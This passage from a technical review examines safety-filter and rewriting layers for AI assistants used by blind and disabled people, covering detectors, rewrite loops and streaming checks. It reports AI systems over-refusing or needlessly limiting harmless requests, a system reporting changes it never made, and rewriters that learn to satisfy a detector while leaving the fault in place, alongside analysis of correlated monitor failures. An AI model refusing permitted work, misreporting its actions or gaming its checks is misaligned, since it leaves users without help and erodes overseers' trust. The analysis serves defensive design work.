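A layer may also block text about disability that nobody would reasonably want to remove. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* and found that they wrongly suppressed speech about identity more often than other speech. The reasons varied by group, and the services were more likely to flag disability-related content for self-harm or health reasons.

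That pattern matters for the self-harm rule in the previous section, which connects a user to a crisis service. If the detector confuses disability with danger, someone who asks how to manage chronic pain at night may hear a suicide hotline number instead of an answer. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in assistive products. A developer can estimate the bias by running harmless sentences through the detector and calculating

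gap = P(flag | harmless, mentions disability) − P(flag | harmless, does not)

A large gap means disabled users will get more of the detector's false alarms, but the detector can still be inaccurate when the gap is near zero.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such gaps arise. It analysed five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They overblocked reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate, and missed hatred expressed in coded language. The main findings concern groups other than disabled people, so applying them to disability is an inference, though Proebsting and colleagues' results are consistent with it.

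Reclaimed words are a particular problem. "Crip", a slur that some disabled people have adopted, appears in the title of Tang and colleagues' paper. A blind student who asks what is on the desk should be able to hear that title. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight current models on 300 posts containing three slurs, none of them about disability. No model reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned. Developers could steer only the systems that took their policy from the prompt, and adding definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. So writing "allow reclaimed words" into a policy is unlikely to be enough.

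The same audit notes that Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring toxic language, is being phased out. Older results from it are now mainly of historical interest, but the language models replacing it have not solved the problem.

Filters can also miss material that disabled people find degrading. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) collected 2,400 generated images of people who were blind or had dwarfism. Leading detectors classified all of them as safe, but disability experts judged that 32.2% of the images of blind people and 37.5% of the images of people with dwarfism broke guidelines developed for those communities. Some of these images showed blind people with blindfolds or mechanical eyes.

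Giving models the guidelines without examples did not fix this. With better prompting, GPT-4o reached F1 scores of 0.50 for one community and 0.78 for the other, compared with about 0.9 for ordinary toxicity detection. F1 combines the share of harmful items a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The study covered images, but a text filter could easily make the same kind of mistake by blocking "crip" in a book title and passing "poor thing" in an answer to a blind user.

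### Settings, notices and fixed limits

A layer that respects consent needs two kinds of rule. The user can change the rules in R through the settings s, but cannot switch off a second, smaller set F. The layer also has to return a notice n when it removes something that matters:

(z, n) = L(q, y, e, R(s, t), F)

The table shows one way to divide the decisions. It follows from the arguments above, and no study has tested it with users.

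| What the layer might remove | Who decides | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing or adult content in a description or caption | The user | The original, unless they have chosen a filter |
| A guess about race, gender or mood | The user, on request | Visible details first, with any guess labelled as a guess |
| A friend's name, recognised from their face | The user and the friend | The name, if both have agreed |
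| A stranger's name, recognised from their face | Fixed limit | A description and a notice that the app does not name strangers |
| Face descriptions where the law is unclear | The company | The reason, and an offer to call a volunteer |
| Words typed into a communication aid | The user | Their exact words |

A user who has never heard of a default setting has not consented to it. The app could ask during setup, "Do you want me to read swear words aloud?", and let the user change the answer by voice. Consent is harder when a caregiver sets up the app for someone with dementia, or a parent sets it up for a child. The person using it should still be able to find out that a filter is on and who chose it.

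Notices should be short and appear only when the user asked for the missing detail or when its absence changes the meaning of the answer. Ainary's instruction to conceal the removal of colours does not meet this standard.

The evidence on how to word refusals comes from ordinary chatbots. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews studies in which users generally preferred refusals that gave an explanation and an alternative. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people described feeling insulted or watched when chatbots refused them during conversations about mental health, and wanted the system to ask what they meant first. "I can't name people from their faces, but I can describe her" is therefore a better notice than "This request violates our policy." If the request is ambiguous, a question such as "Do you want a description, or the name on the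 badge?" may avoid the refusal.

The layer can also keep the original draft for a few minutes and read it aloud when the user says "original". This makes a mistaken removal easy to undo, but it needs limits. The replay should not include a dose that the layer cut because the label was unreadable, or a stranger's name. If another company had already blurred the photograph, there is no fuller draft to play, so the app should not offer one.

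Fixed limits should be few, and the company should publish them. They should not cover swearing, but they should cover sexual content involving children and naming strangers from their faces, because the user cannot consent for the strangers. The company may have to add a legal restriction for a time, but it should give the reason and review the restriction when the law changes, as it may now have in Illinois.

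## Building the rewriter and its checks

Once the rules exist, a developer has to build software that applies them to every draft. The usual design is a loop that finds a breach, changes the words that caused it, checks the result and stops after a fixed number of failed tries. Nearly all the measurements of such loops come from chatbots and software agents.

### The loop, step by step

The layer receives the question q, the draft y, the rules, and any extra evidence e, such as a sharpness score for the photo. It may try at most B rewrites.

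```
rules = R(s, t) + F
z = y
breaches = detect(q, z, e, rules)
tries = 0

while breaches and tries < B:
    if any breach is major:
        return fallback(breaches)
    words = locate(z, breaches)
    z = rewrite(q, z, words, breaches)
    breaches = detect(q, z, e, rules)
    tries = tries + 1

if breaches:
    return fallback(breaches)
return z
```

Suppose a blind man at a kerb asks what is in front of him, and the base model drafts: "There is a zebra crossing ahead and the road is clear. A bike is leaning against the post on your left." The detector reports a breach of the rule against false assurance, which this product treats as repairable. The locating step marks "and the road is clear". The rewriter receives the question, the draft, the marked words and that one rule, without other rules that might prompt it to remove colours or shorten sentences. It returns: "There is a zebra crossing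 ahead, but I can't tell whether it is safe to cross. A bike is leaning against the post on your left." The detector finds no breach in the new version, so the system reads it to him.

The rewriter could also have produced "There is a zebra crossing ahead with no cars in sight", which repeats the false assurance in new words. The loop runs the detector again after each rewrite to catch such failures. If it checked only before each rewrite, it would deliver its last attempt unchecked. The recheck should also compare each version with the original draft, since several small edits can add up to a loss of meaning.

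### Choosing a detector

A word list is the fastest detector, but it catches only what its author thought of. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested detectors on actions that software agents might propose, such as deleting a database. A list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions it should have blocked. A set of 174 rules missed only 13.4% overall, but missed 52.9% in a collection of cases the rules were not written for.

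A list containing "the road is clear" would catch the draft at the kerb but miss "no cars in sight". It would also flag "I can't tell whether the road is clear", which follows the rule. If the rewriter kept using that sentence, the loop would run out of tries and the man would get a fallback instead of a good answer.

A classifier learns to label text from examples, so it can recognise a paraphrase if its training data contained similar ones. But it may react to alarming words in the question when it should be judging the answer. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired the same 250 safe answers with safe questions and then with unsafe ones. The share of answers that the classifier Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe questions. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging answers, showed no increase. A blind parent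 might ask, "How many of these would be an overdose for a toddler?" A sensible reply that gives the number for a poisons helpline should not go to the rewriter just because the question contains "overdose".

A language model can follow a written policy. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of applying a safety policy to the same base model, using 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe. Another language model labelled the final answers.

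| Method | Unsafe requests that got harmful help (of 200) | Harmless requests refused or needlessly limited (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 44 | 5 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 | 83 |
| Language model judges the draft, then the base model repairs it | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

PL-Guard splits the judgement into small statements that are either true or false. For the kerb these might be "the draft says the way is clear" and "the user is about to cross a road". A language model estimates the probability of each statement from how strongly it favours the word "True" over "False":

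p = P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

A short logic program then combines the probabilities, and a breach counts if its probability is above 0.5. When the detector makes a mistake, the developer can see which statement caused it. A policy with 16 statements made fewer errors of both kinds than one with four, but 24 statements brought no further improvement.

PL-Guard's strictness led to 36 bad refusals, nearly three times as many as with the simpler judge. In an assistive product, each one could leave someone without the only description available. PL-Guard therefore suits rules about doses and roads better than rules about tone. Both repair methods also took about 30 seconds per request, far too long for speech.

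### Four ways to repair a draft

| Repair | What the man at the kerb hears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "There is a zebra crossing ahead. A bike is leaning against the post on your left." | He may take the silence about traffic as a sign that the road is clear. |
| Template | The same two sentences, then a fixed one: "I can't tell whether it is safe to cross." | The fixed sentence fits only situations that the developer foresaw. |
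| Small edit | "There is a zebra crossing ahead, but I can't tell whether it is safe to cross. A bike is leaning against the post on your left." | Other sentences may still depend on the words that changed. |
| Full rewrite | "You are at a zebra crossing, with a bike against the post on your left. I can't tell whether it is safe to cross." | Any detail can change, including "left". |

A sensible policy is to make the smallest repair that fixes the breach. The rewriter only needs to delete "as you can see". A template works well for answers about roads and unreadable doses, because a developer can test a fixed sentence before release. Putting an answer into plain language usually takes a full rewrite, since the difficulty runs through the whole answer.

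Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, measured how much usefulness an answer can lose in a full rewrite. They took 426 answers from four leading models. Each answer had scored below 7 out of 10 on their company's own measure of responsible AI. They allowed each method up to three tries. A language model rated the usefulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the originals averaged 4.70.

| Method | Answers that passed | Usefulness |
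|---|---|---|
| Ask the base model again, without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Tell the base model what was wrong and ask it to revise | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Send the answer and the feedback to a separate safety-tuned rewriter | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate rewriter's answers almost always passed the evaluator's checks, but they were 22% less useful. Giving feedback to the base model preserved usefulness but fixed far fewer answers. Part of the difference comes from three criteria, such as citing sources, that almost every answer failed. Without those criteria, 86.6% of the answers passed after feedback and 79.8% after a plain retry, so the feedback itself added only about seven percentage points.

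Revising can also make an answer worse. Of the 169 answers that the base model failed to fix with feedback, 21 were lower in quality afterward. A layer that runs out of tries should therefore never deliver its latest attempt on the assumption that it is an improvement.

If the draft leaves out a position or a number shown in the photograph, it still has to go back to the base model, which has the image. A separate rewriter makes more sense when the draft contains everything the user needs and only the wording is wrong.

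### Correcting minor breaches and rejecting major ones

The pseudocode sends minor breaches to the rewriter and major ones straight to the fallback. *Carolina Guide*, the assistant for university policies, uses this two-tier scheme, although another part of the paper describes replacing any violating draft with a standard refusal. In a small test, the assistant correctly refused 12 of 14 unsafe queries and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. In one of the two misses, it answered a question about one campus with another campus's policy. The test did not measure the corrections separately, so it is evidence only for the refusals.

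Developers of assistive AI have to decide which breaches are major, based on both their severity and whether the draft contains what the rewriter needs to repair them. The phrase "as you can see" is harmless and easy to delete. An assurance about a road is dangerous but repairable, because a template can replace it without any new facts. A dose that the label does not support is also dangerous, but the draft contains nothing to replace it with, so the rewriter should not try to repair it.

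The developer can apply the two tiers to each sentence, so that the layer can reject a dose without rejecting the whole answer. But when a user talks about self-harm, the layer should go straight to the handover, because rewriting the rest of the draft would delay help.

### PolicyMem gives the rewriter the broken rule

A rewriter needs more than an "unsafe" label to identify what to change in a draft. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete loop that identifies which policies the draft broke and passes them to the rewriter.

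The system stores each policy in two forms, as a description in English and as a set of eight directions in a space with 256 dimensions. A language model converts the question and draft together into an arrow v of length 1 in the same space. If D_p holds the eight directions for policy p, the evidence that the draft breaks that policy is

a_p = ‖D_pᵀ v‖²

This score is the share of the arrow's squared length that lies along the policy's directions, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. One draft can score high on several policies. The loop then runs as follows:

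1. The detector condenses all the scores into seven numbers, including the highest score and its lead over the next one, and decides from these whether the draft is safe.
2. If the draft is unsafe, the system looks up the descriptions of the highest-scoring policies.
3. The rewriter receives the question, the draft and those descriptions, and writes a new answer.
4. The same detector scores the new answer. If it is still unsafe, the rewriter gets the latest version and the policies that now score highest.
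5. After B failed attempts, the user gets a refusal.

The system can also find which words are at fault by hiding one phrase at a time and recalculating a_p. In the kerb example, hiding "the road is clear" should make the score for a road policy drop sharply, while hiding the mention of the bike should hardly change it. Bei and colleagues use this method to explain the detector's decisions, but their rewriter works from the policy descriptions and receives no information about which words are at fault.

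The rewriter was trained using the detector's ratings. It generated several revisions of each unsafe answer, and the one the detector rated most clearly safe became a training example. A further round trained the rewriter to favor revisions the detector accepted over those it rejected. This method doesn't need human-written corrections, but it trains the rewriter to satisfy one particular detector.

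That detector accepted 99.1% of the rewrites after one try and at least 99.9% within three. Two outside language models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, graded single rewrites from five safety benchmarks on broader criteria. Each rewrite had to be safe, keep the legitimate information and help with any legitimate part of the request. On average, 76.8% met every criterion that applied, compared with 37.8% for an untrained model of the same size and 69.3% for a larger untrained one.

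The outside models gave the rewrites an average of 3.98 out of 4 for safety, but only 3.50 for keeping information and 2.84 for helpfulness. Most of the failures were therefore probably safe answers that had lost something useful, a loss that PolicyMem's own recheck does not test for. An assistive layer with the same recheck could tell the man at the kerb "Please be careful near roads" and record the rewrite as a success.

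A developer can add a policy by writing one description, but the rewriter may also need labelled examples. When Bei and colleagues added a set of policies without any, detection reached 92% of its fully trained level. The system was much worse at identifying which new policy a draft had broken, scoring 0.271 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 50 examples per policy, it reached 93% of its fully trained performance. If a developer adds a road policy without examples, the system might therefore detect a breach but give the rewriter the wrong rule. The benchmarks cover subjects such as violence, hate and privacy, so detecting a breach in a harmless-looking sentence about a road could take even more examples.

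### "Safety Reconstructed" finds the words to replace

Lek and colleagues designed LLaDA-Guard to make much smaller edits. It uses a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas most other language models write from left to right.

To judge a text x, the guard hides some of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. It estimates how well it can restore them if it assumes that the text is unsafe, and again if it assumes that the text is safe. The difference is its score:

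g = log P(x | unsafe) − log P(x | safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. To find the words responsible, the guard masks each token i in turn and calculates how far the score falls:

Δᵢ = g − g₋ᵢ

where g₋ᵢ is the score with that token masked. The tokens with the largest falls are the riskiest. The guard masks those tokens and fills the gaps with words that suit a safe text. A separate model, Qwen3Guard 8B, then judges the result, and the process repeats until the judge accepts the text or the budget runs out.

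The budget limits how many tokens the method may replace. Lek and colleagues number the budgets from 1 to 5 but do not state how many tokens each step adds.

| Budget | Texts converted to safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% |
| 2 | 47.9% |
| 3 | 53.3% |
| 4 | 57.1% |
| 5 | 60.7% |

The second step added about ten percentage points, and the fifth added fewer than four. Masking each token was clearly better than the usual shortcut of looking at which words get the most attention from the model. With the same guard, that shortcut converted 21.3% of texts at the smallest budget and 53.0% at the largest.

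These texts were user requests, not model answers, so the experiment did not test output rewriting. Results also varied widely across the three datasets. The method converted 99% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of short test questions, but 55% in ToxicChat and only 17% in OpenAI's moderation data. Those three figures average 57.0%, not the reported 60.7%, so one of the published tables may contain an error or show results for a smaller budget. Lek and colleagues present the rewriting as a proof of concept.

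A more basic problem is that the guard can make a request safe by changing what it means. In one of their examples, it changed a request for the best ways to "cause the end of the world" into one for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". In an answer about medicine, the same process could mask the "eight" in "take eight tablets" and replace it with "two" because "two" is common in safe text, without any evidence that two was the right dose.

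Masking is therefore more promising for locating a fault than for filling the gap. An assistive layer could use it to mark a phrase such as "the road is clear" and then replace it with a tested template. It could also get the broken rule from a system like PolicyMem, which would give the rewriter both the location of the fault and the reason it is a fault. No published test has combined the two methods.

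### Following 1,000 answers through the loop

This example uses invented rates to show how errors at each step combine. Suppose a base model drafts 1,000 answers, 50 of them unsafe. The detector catches 90% of the unsafe answers, the rewriter repairs 60% of those caught, and the recheck stops 80% of the failed repairs.

| Step | Calculation | Unsafe answers | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|
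| Detector misses the breach | 50 × 0.1 | 5 | The user gets them |
| Rewriter succeeds | 45 × 0.6 | 27 | The user gets a safe version |
| Rewriter fails, recheck stops the result | 18 × 0.8 | 14.4 | The user gets a fallback |
| Rewriter fails, recheck misses the result | 18 × 0.2 | 3.6 | The user gets them |

About 8.6 unsafe answers get through, compared with 50 without the layer. In general, with u unsafe drafts, a detection rate d, a repair rate r and a recheck rate c,

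unsafe answers delivered = u × [(1 − d) + d(1 − r)(1 − c)]

The detector missed five of the 8.6 unsafe answers that remain. Even a perfect rewriter would not fix those five, so the developer should usually improve the detector first. But a more sensitive detector tends to raise more false alarms. If it flagged 5% of the 950 safe answers, the rewriter would receive about 48 safe answers and 45 unsafe ones, and each unnecessary rewrite could damage a good answer.

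Allowing extra attempts also increases the number of unsafe answers delivered. If the layer may rewrite up to three times and every attempt has the same chances, fallbacks drop from 14.4 to about 1.5 and successful repairs rise from 27 to about 38. But unsafe answers delivered rise from 8.6 to about 10.1, because each extra attempt can produce another unsafe answer that the recheck misses. The extra attempts are worthwhile for a rule about phrasing, but a single attempt is safer for a rule about doses.

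The two-tier scheme has the opposite effect. If 20 of the 50 unsafe drafts contain major breaches and the layer rejects every one it detects, about 7.2 unsafe answers get through. But 18 users immediately get a fallback, even though the rewriter would have repaired about 11 of their answers.

### When both checks miss the same faults

The calculation assumes that the recheck stops 80% of failed repairs. That figure is optimistic if the recheck has the same weaknesses as the detector that guided the rewriter. The rewriter may remove only the signs that the detector recognises and leave the fault in place, for example by changing "the road is clear" to "no cars in sight".

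| Failed repairs that the recheck stops | Rewrites that it accepts | Unsafe answers delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 8.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 14.0 |
| 20% | 92% | 19.4 |
| None | 100% | 23.0 |

The recheck's acceptance rate rises as the recheck gets worse. A developer who watched only that rate would think the rewriter was improving while the number of unsafe answers nearly tripled. An acceptance rate like PolicyMem's 99.1% therefore also needs an outside test, which Bei and colleagues provided.

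Yang's experiment gives a rough idea of how often two checks miss the same cases. It included 560 agent actions that a detector should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been unrelated, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both models, but 5.2% did. Only 1.3% got past both a language model and the set of 174 pattern rules, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated errors.

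When one language model missed an action, the other missed it about half the time, while the pattern rules missed it about 12% of the time. If the developer added another check for the five unsafe answers that the detector missed, a second language model would miss about 2.5 of them at Yang's rates, and the pattern rules about 0.6. The exact numbers would differ for spoken answers, and Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks.

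Using a model from another company may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, but also that more accurate models make more similar errors. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to the research summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were still correlated with those of models built specifically for making judgements.

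Pattern rules complement language models better because they work differently, though they miss breaches that nobody wrote a pattern for. Yang found that the rules' errors overlapped more with the language models' errors on an outside collection where every check missed most cases. The developer of an assistive product would need to write patterns for that product's hazards, including the many ways of saying that a road is clear.

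The best recheck would use information that the rewriter does not have. *RAVEN* (Cao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets blind and low-vision people ask about a virtual 3D scene and change it. The system's accessibility rules and instructions for avoiding errors are in the model's prompt, and nothing checks the reply separately. When eight blind and low-vision people tried it, 74 of their 336 requests (22%) failed. In an earlier pilot, the system sometimes reported changes it had not made.

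Given only the sentence "I have made the bench bigger", a second language model could not detect that it was false. But RAVEN keeps a record of every important object's size, colour and position, so a few lines of code could compare the bench before and after. Although a phone camera provides no such record of a street, the layer can check a rewritten dose from a medicine label against a separate text reader or the caregiver's list.

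## Keeping the layer fast enough for speech

Each pass of detecting and rewriting adds a delay, which the listener hears as silence. In interviews for *Sighted by Default* (2025), three of the seven blind and low-vision participants who had used AI assistants named delay as a main barrier. One had asked an assistant to say when it recognised a door, then pointed the camera at the door for a long time and heard nothing.

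An assistant can reduce the delay by speaking before the answer is complete, but the layer won't have checked the rest. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the same choice for text on a screen. A product can hold the answer back, which adds delay, or show it early and risk that the user reads something unsafe before the check finishes. Releasing an answer early is riskier in speech, because an app can delete a sentence from a screen but can't take back "you can cross now" after someone has heard it and stepped off the kerb.

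### Whole answer, sentence or token

A layer can check the whole answer, each sentence, or each token. Suppose a blind woman asks what is in front of her, and the base model drafts, "You are at a crossing. The button is on your left. You can cross now." The third sentence breaks the rule against false assurance.

| What the layer checks | When speech starts | What she hears |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | After the model has written the last word | A repaired answer, with no sign that anything was wrong |
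| Each sentence before its release | After the first sentence | The first two sentences, perhaps a pause, then "I can't tell whether it is safe to cross." |
| Each token as it goes to the voice | Almost at once | The first two sentences, then "You can cross" and silence |

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with answers that averaged 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about ten. If the base model writes 40 tokens a second, checking the whole answer before speaking delays speech by at least four seconds, whereas the first chunk is ready to check after a quarter of a second.

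After that, the voice falls behind the text. Ten tokens are roughly 40 characters, which take nearly three seconds to say at a normal 15 characters a second. The voice is still on the second chunk when the model finishes writing, so the layer can check the opening sentence alone, start speaking, and check the complete draft before she hears most of it.

Some rules need the complete draft. A layer can't move a hazard warning to the front if it has already spoken the opening, and it can't tell that a daily maximum is missing until the draft ends. Waiting for the whole answer makes sense for a question about medicine, where a few seconds rarely matter.

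Stopping speech in the middle of a sentence is risky even when the detector is right. If the draft says "You can cross only when the signal beeps" and the voice stops after "cross", the listener hears permission to cross without the condition. The layer should therefore release whole sentences, even if the detector examines single tokens.

### What the streaming checks cost

SentGuard holds each chunk in a buffer and releases it only after checking it. A check took 36 milliseconds on average. In a simulation, pausing the base model for all 16 checks added 576 milliseconds to an answer. Checking one chunk while the model wrote the next added only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second.

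Across five safety benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Running an ordinary detector on every sentence doesn't achieve this. On the researchers' own benchmark, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe answers at some point, probably because it was trained on complete answers and is less accurate on fragments. Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm.

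Other guards judge every token as the base model writes it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate model that labels each one safe, unsafe or controversial. A second model is a heavy load for a small device. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared this design with two lighter ones on a small local model: a probe that reads the base model's internal states, and their own ToRA, which runs the safety check inside the base model's calculations. They set each detector to flag at most 5% of safe answers in a calibration set.

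| Check | Extra time per token | Unsafe answers caught | Typical lag after the unsafe part begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model | 86% | 84.7% | 7 tokens |
| Probe | 1.6% | 71.8% | 7 tokens |
| ToRA | 3.5% | 83.6% | 5 tokens |

Five tokens take a little over a second to say. If the system spoke each token as soon as the model produced it, the woman at the crossing would hear all of "You can cross now" before the alarm. A one-sentence buffer would usually prevent her from hearing any of it, but the lags are medians, so half of the detections take at least that long.

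*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before releasing it. This increased the time to generate a 1,024-token answer from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, which is still about 47 tokens a second. Speech uses about four, so a listener wouldn't notice the difference. However, ADTGuard, ToRA and the probe all need the base model's internal states, which are rarely available for a rented model, while a sentence guard needs only the text.

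All of these systems detect without rewriting. Generating a replacement sentence takes extra time, but some of that work can happen while earlier sentences are playing. A rewriter as fast as Ainary's could repair the third sentence while the second was playing, but repairing the first would cause a silence before speech began.

Base models that produce sound directly are a harder case. Yu and colleagues tested only text, and they point out that unsafe content in audio may have no clear sentence boundaries. A layer behind such a model would have to transcribe the speech before checking it.

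### Speaking before the answer is ready

Commercial voice systems often start speaking before they have the result they need. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) found that GPT-Live did this in 65% of the responses that depended on a result. In an assistive product, the filler phrase "Let me look" is harmless because it makes no claim about the scene.

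Longer fillers are riskier. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes models that talk through their reasoning to fill the silence. A blind pedestrian could then hear "this might be a green light" while the model is still considering the idea, before any check. The model can also keep talking after the answer is ready, and the researchers measured this delay separately. An assistive layer should check this speech like any other and cut it off when the answer is ready.

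*Ottilie* (2026), a virtual host for live shopping broadcasts, follows the first half of that advice. Its output gate checks everything the audience could hear, including the system's own fallback lines. Its developers also found that captions ran more than ten seconds ahead of the voice, so they now release each caption with its audio. With early captions, someone who reads while listening would see a sentence that the layer was about to remove.

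In *SayWhen*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) treat early speech as a commitment that the system cannot revoke. Their customer-service agent predicts several ways a caller might finish a request and says only what fits all of them. Once a caller has said "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether", the agent can already say "I'll pull up the order". It prepares the audio without playing it and cancels it if the caller's next words make it wrong.

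Speaking early brought a modest benefit. On 72 unfinished requests, the agent said something useful early without a mismatch in 6.0% of cases, and it never said anything that turned out to be wrong. Acting on the single most likely prediction raised the share to 8.2% but produced some mismatches. A fixed list of common shop requests worked much better, at 31.7%. In a separate simulation of 30 shop tasks, however, the agent completed 16 whether it spoke early or waited.

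An assistive layer could still prepare speech privately by synthesising a sentence while the detector checks it, then playing the audio only if the sentence passes. The check would add no delay unless it took longer than the synthesis.

A bolder method is to start the real answer and correct it if necessary. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a tiny model on the device to write the opening words and a large cloud model to continue them. The tiny model produced four words in 55 milliseconds. The cloud model had to correct 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of 16-word ones.

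Fifteen people ranked three ways of making the correction in written text. They liked a smooth change of direction best and an explicit "Correction:" least, although Cheng and colleagues recommend the explicit version when the stakes are high. Someone listening beside traffic could easily miss a smooth change of direction, so the explicit version is the right one there.

### The four routes in Audo-Sight

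The 2026 version of Audo-Sight, by Bradshaw and colleagues, applies this idea to blind users. A small classifier first takes about 9 milliseconds to decide from the wording whether a question is urgent. A second classifier decides whether one of three specialist models, for recognising faces, reading text and detecting objects, can answer it. All other questions go to general models. Together, the two decisions produce four routes.

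| Question | Who answers | What happens before speech |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, suits a specialist | A specialist model | The response editor rewrites the result |
| Urgent, suits a specialist | A specialist model | Nothing |
| Normal, general | GPT-5 in the cloud | Nothing |
| Urgent, general | Gemma 3 4B on a local computer, and GPT-5 | A merger combines the two answers |

The response editor is the rewriting layer. It serves only the first route, where it turns raw results into replies. If the user asks, "Is there anyone I know here?" and face recognition returns only "John Doe", the editor produces "Yes, John Doe is here." It can also restore a letter that the text reader missed, or remove people from a list when the user asked about objects.

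Bradshaw and colleagues bypass the editor for urgent questions because it adds "a notable latency overhead", which they don't quantify. They give no such reason for the normal general route, where GPT-5's answer is also spoken without editing. This gap is odd because GPT-5, unlike a face recogniser that returns only a name, might produce an instruction such as "look under your chair".

Speed is a weak reason to leave answers unchecked on that route. GPT-5's complete answer arrived only about 200 milliseconds after its first words, because the connection delivered the text almost all at once. Waiting for the whole answer and checking it would therefore add only about 200 milliseconds plus the time the check takes. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest sending general answers through the editor in future.

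Audo-Sight produced the first words of urgent answers about 80% sooner than GPT-5 alone. That figure excludes speech synthesis and depends on the mix of questions. The researchers sent half of their test questions to the specialist models, which are far faster than any general model. A user who mostly asked general questions would gain less.

### Merging a second answer into speech

On the urgent general route, the local and cloud models start together. If the cloud model produces text first, the system stops the local model and reads out the cloud answer. Usually the local model wins, and the voice begins on its answer. When the full cloud answer arrives, the system has to estimate how much of the local answer the user will have heard by the time the merger, another language model, can take over. That number of characters is

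p = ⌈w × (t₂ − t₁ + T)⌉

Here w is the speaking rate of 15 characters a second, t₁ is when the first local phrase arrived, t₂ is when the cloud answer was complete, and T is half a second, long enough for the merger to produce its first phrase in 95% of cases. The brackets mean round up. The system then extends p to the next punctuation mark, or to a whole word if there is none, and deletes the rest of the local answer. The merger receives the part the user will have heard and the full cloud answer, with instructions to treat the cloud answer as true, correct any mistakes and avoid repetition.

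Suppose a traveller who is late for a flight asks the way to gate B12. After one second the local model replies, "Gate B12 is to your left, past the shop. Keep going until you reach the escalator." After three seconds the cloud answer arrives and puts the gate on the right. Then

p = 15 × (3 − 1 + 0.5) = 37.5, which rounds up to 38

The 38th character falls inside "shop", so the system lets the voice finish the sentence at character 40 and deletes the part about the escalator. The merger might continue, "Correction, gate B12 is to your right."

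The traveller hears "left" 1.6 seconds after the speech starts, but doesn't hear "right" until about 5.1 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.2 metres a second, they could walk about four metres the wrong way in between. This is a nuisance in a terminal, but at a kerb it could put someone in front of a car.

Some blind people listen at over 500 words a minute, about three times the usual rate. If w rises to match, p rises with it, and the listener hears three times as much of the unverified answer before the correction. If w stays at 15, the voice runs out of words and stops. At normal speed, 84% of the merged answers played without a break, and breaks became more common as the speed rose. Bradshaw and colleagues also report few interruptions at ten times normal speed, but that measure leaves out the silence a fast listener would be most likely to notice, between the end of a local answer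 and the start of the merged one.

### One pair in four contradicts itself

Three researchers compared the local and cloud answers that reached the merger. The two answers gave the same information in 48% of pairs, added to each other in 25%, and contradicted each other in 27%. Assuming the cloud model is usually right when the two conflict, a user who asks the general models an urgent question runs a substantial risk of hearing a wrong answer first.

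A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored the merged answers out of 100. For comparison, it also scored answers from the crudest method, which reads the whole cloud answer aloud after whatever the voice has already said.

| What the judge scored | Merger | Cloud answer simply added |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 95.0 | 70.9 |
| Handling contradictions | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Including new information | 71.3 | 81.6 |
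| Fluency | 71.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 74.9 | 64.5 |

The merger does better overall because it repeats less and sounds smoother. It handles contradictions no better than adding the second answer, scoring 62.0 against 64.0. On only the contradictory pairs, the two were nearly tied, at 68.2 and 67.4. The merger also drops more of the new information. A person checked 30% of the judge's scores and found them largely accurate.

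This trade-off is wrong for urgent answers, because repetition wastes only a second or two, while a correction that the listener doesn't notice leaves the mistake in place. A simple remedy would be to compare the two answers first. If they agree, the system can merge them smoothly, waiting for the next punctuation mark before changing the style. If they conflict about a direction, a number or a hazard, the system should stop the voice at once, say "Correction" and give the cloud answer.

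### Eight blind people try it

Eight legally blind people aged 41 to 74, four of them blind from birth, compared Audo-Sight with GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They imagined ordering food in a restaurant and catching a flight. Each situation used three photographs taken in advance, and participants typed their questions into a web page. Everyone tried both systems in each situation, and the researchers alternated the order.

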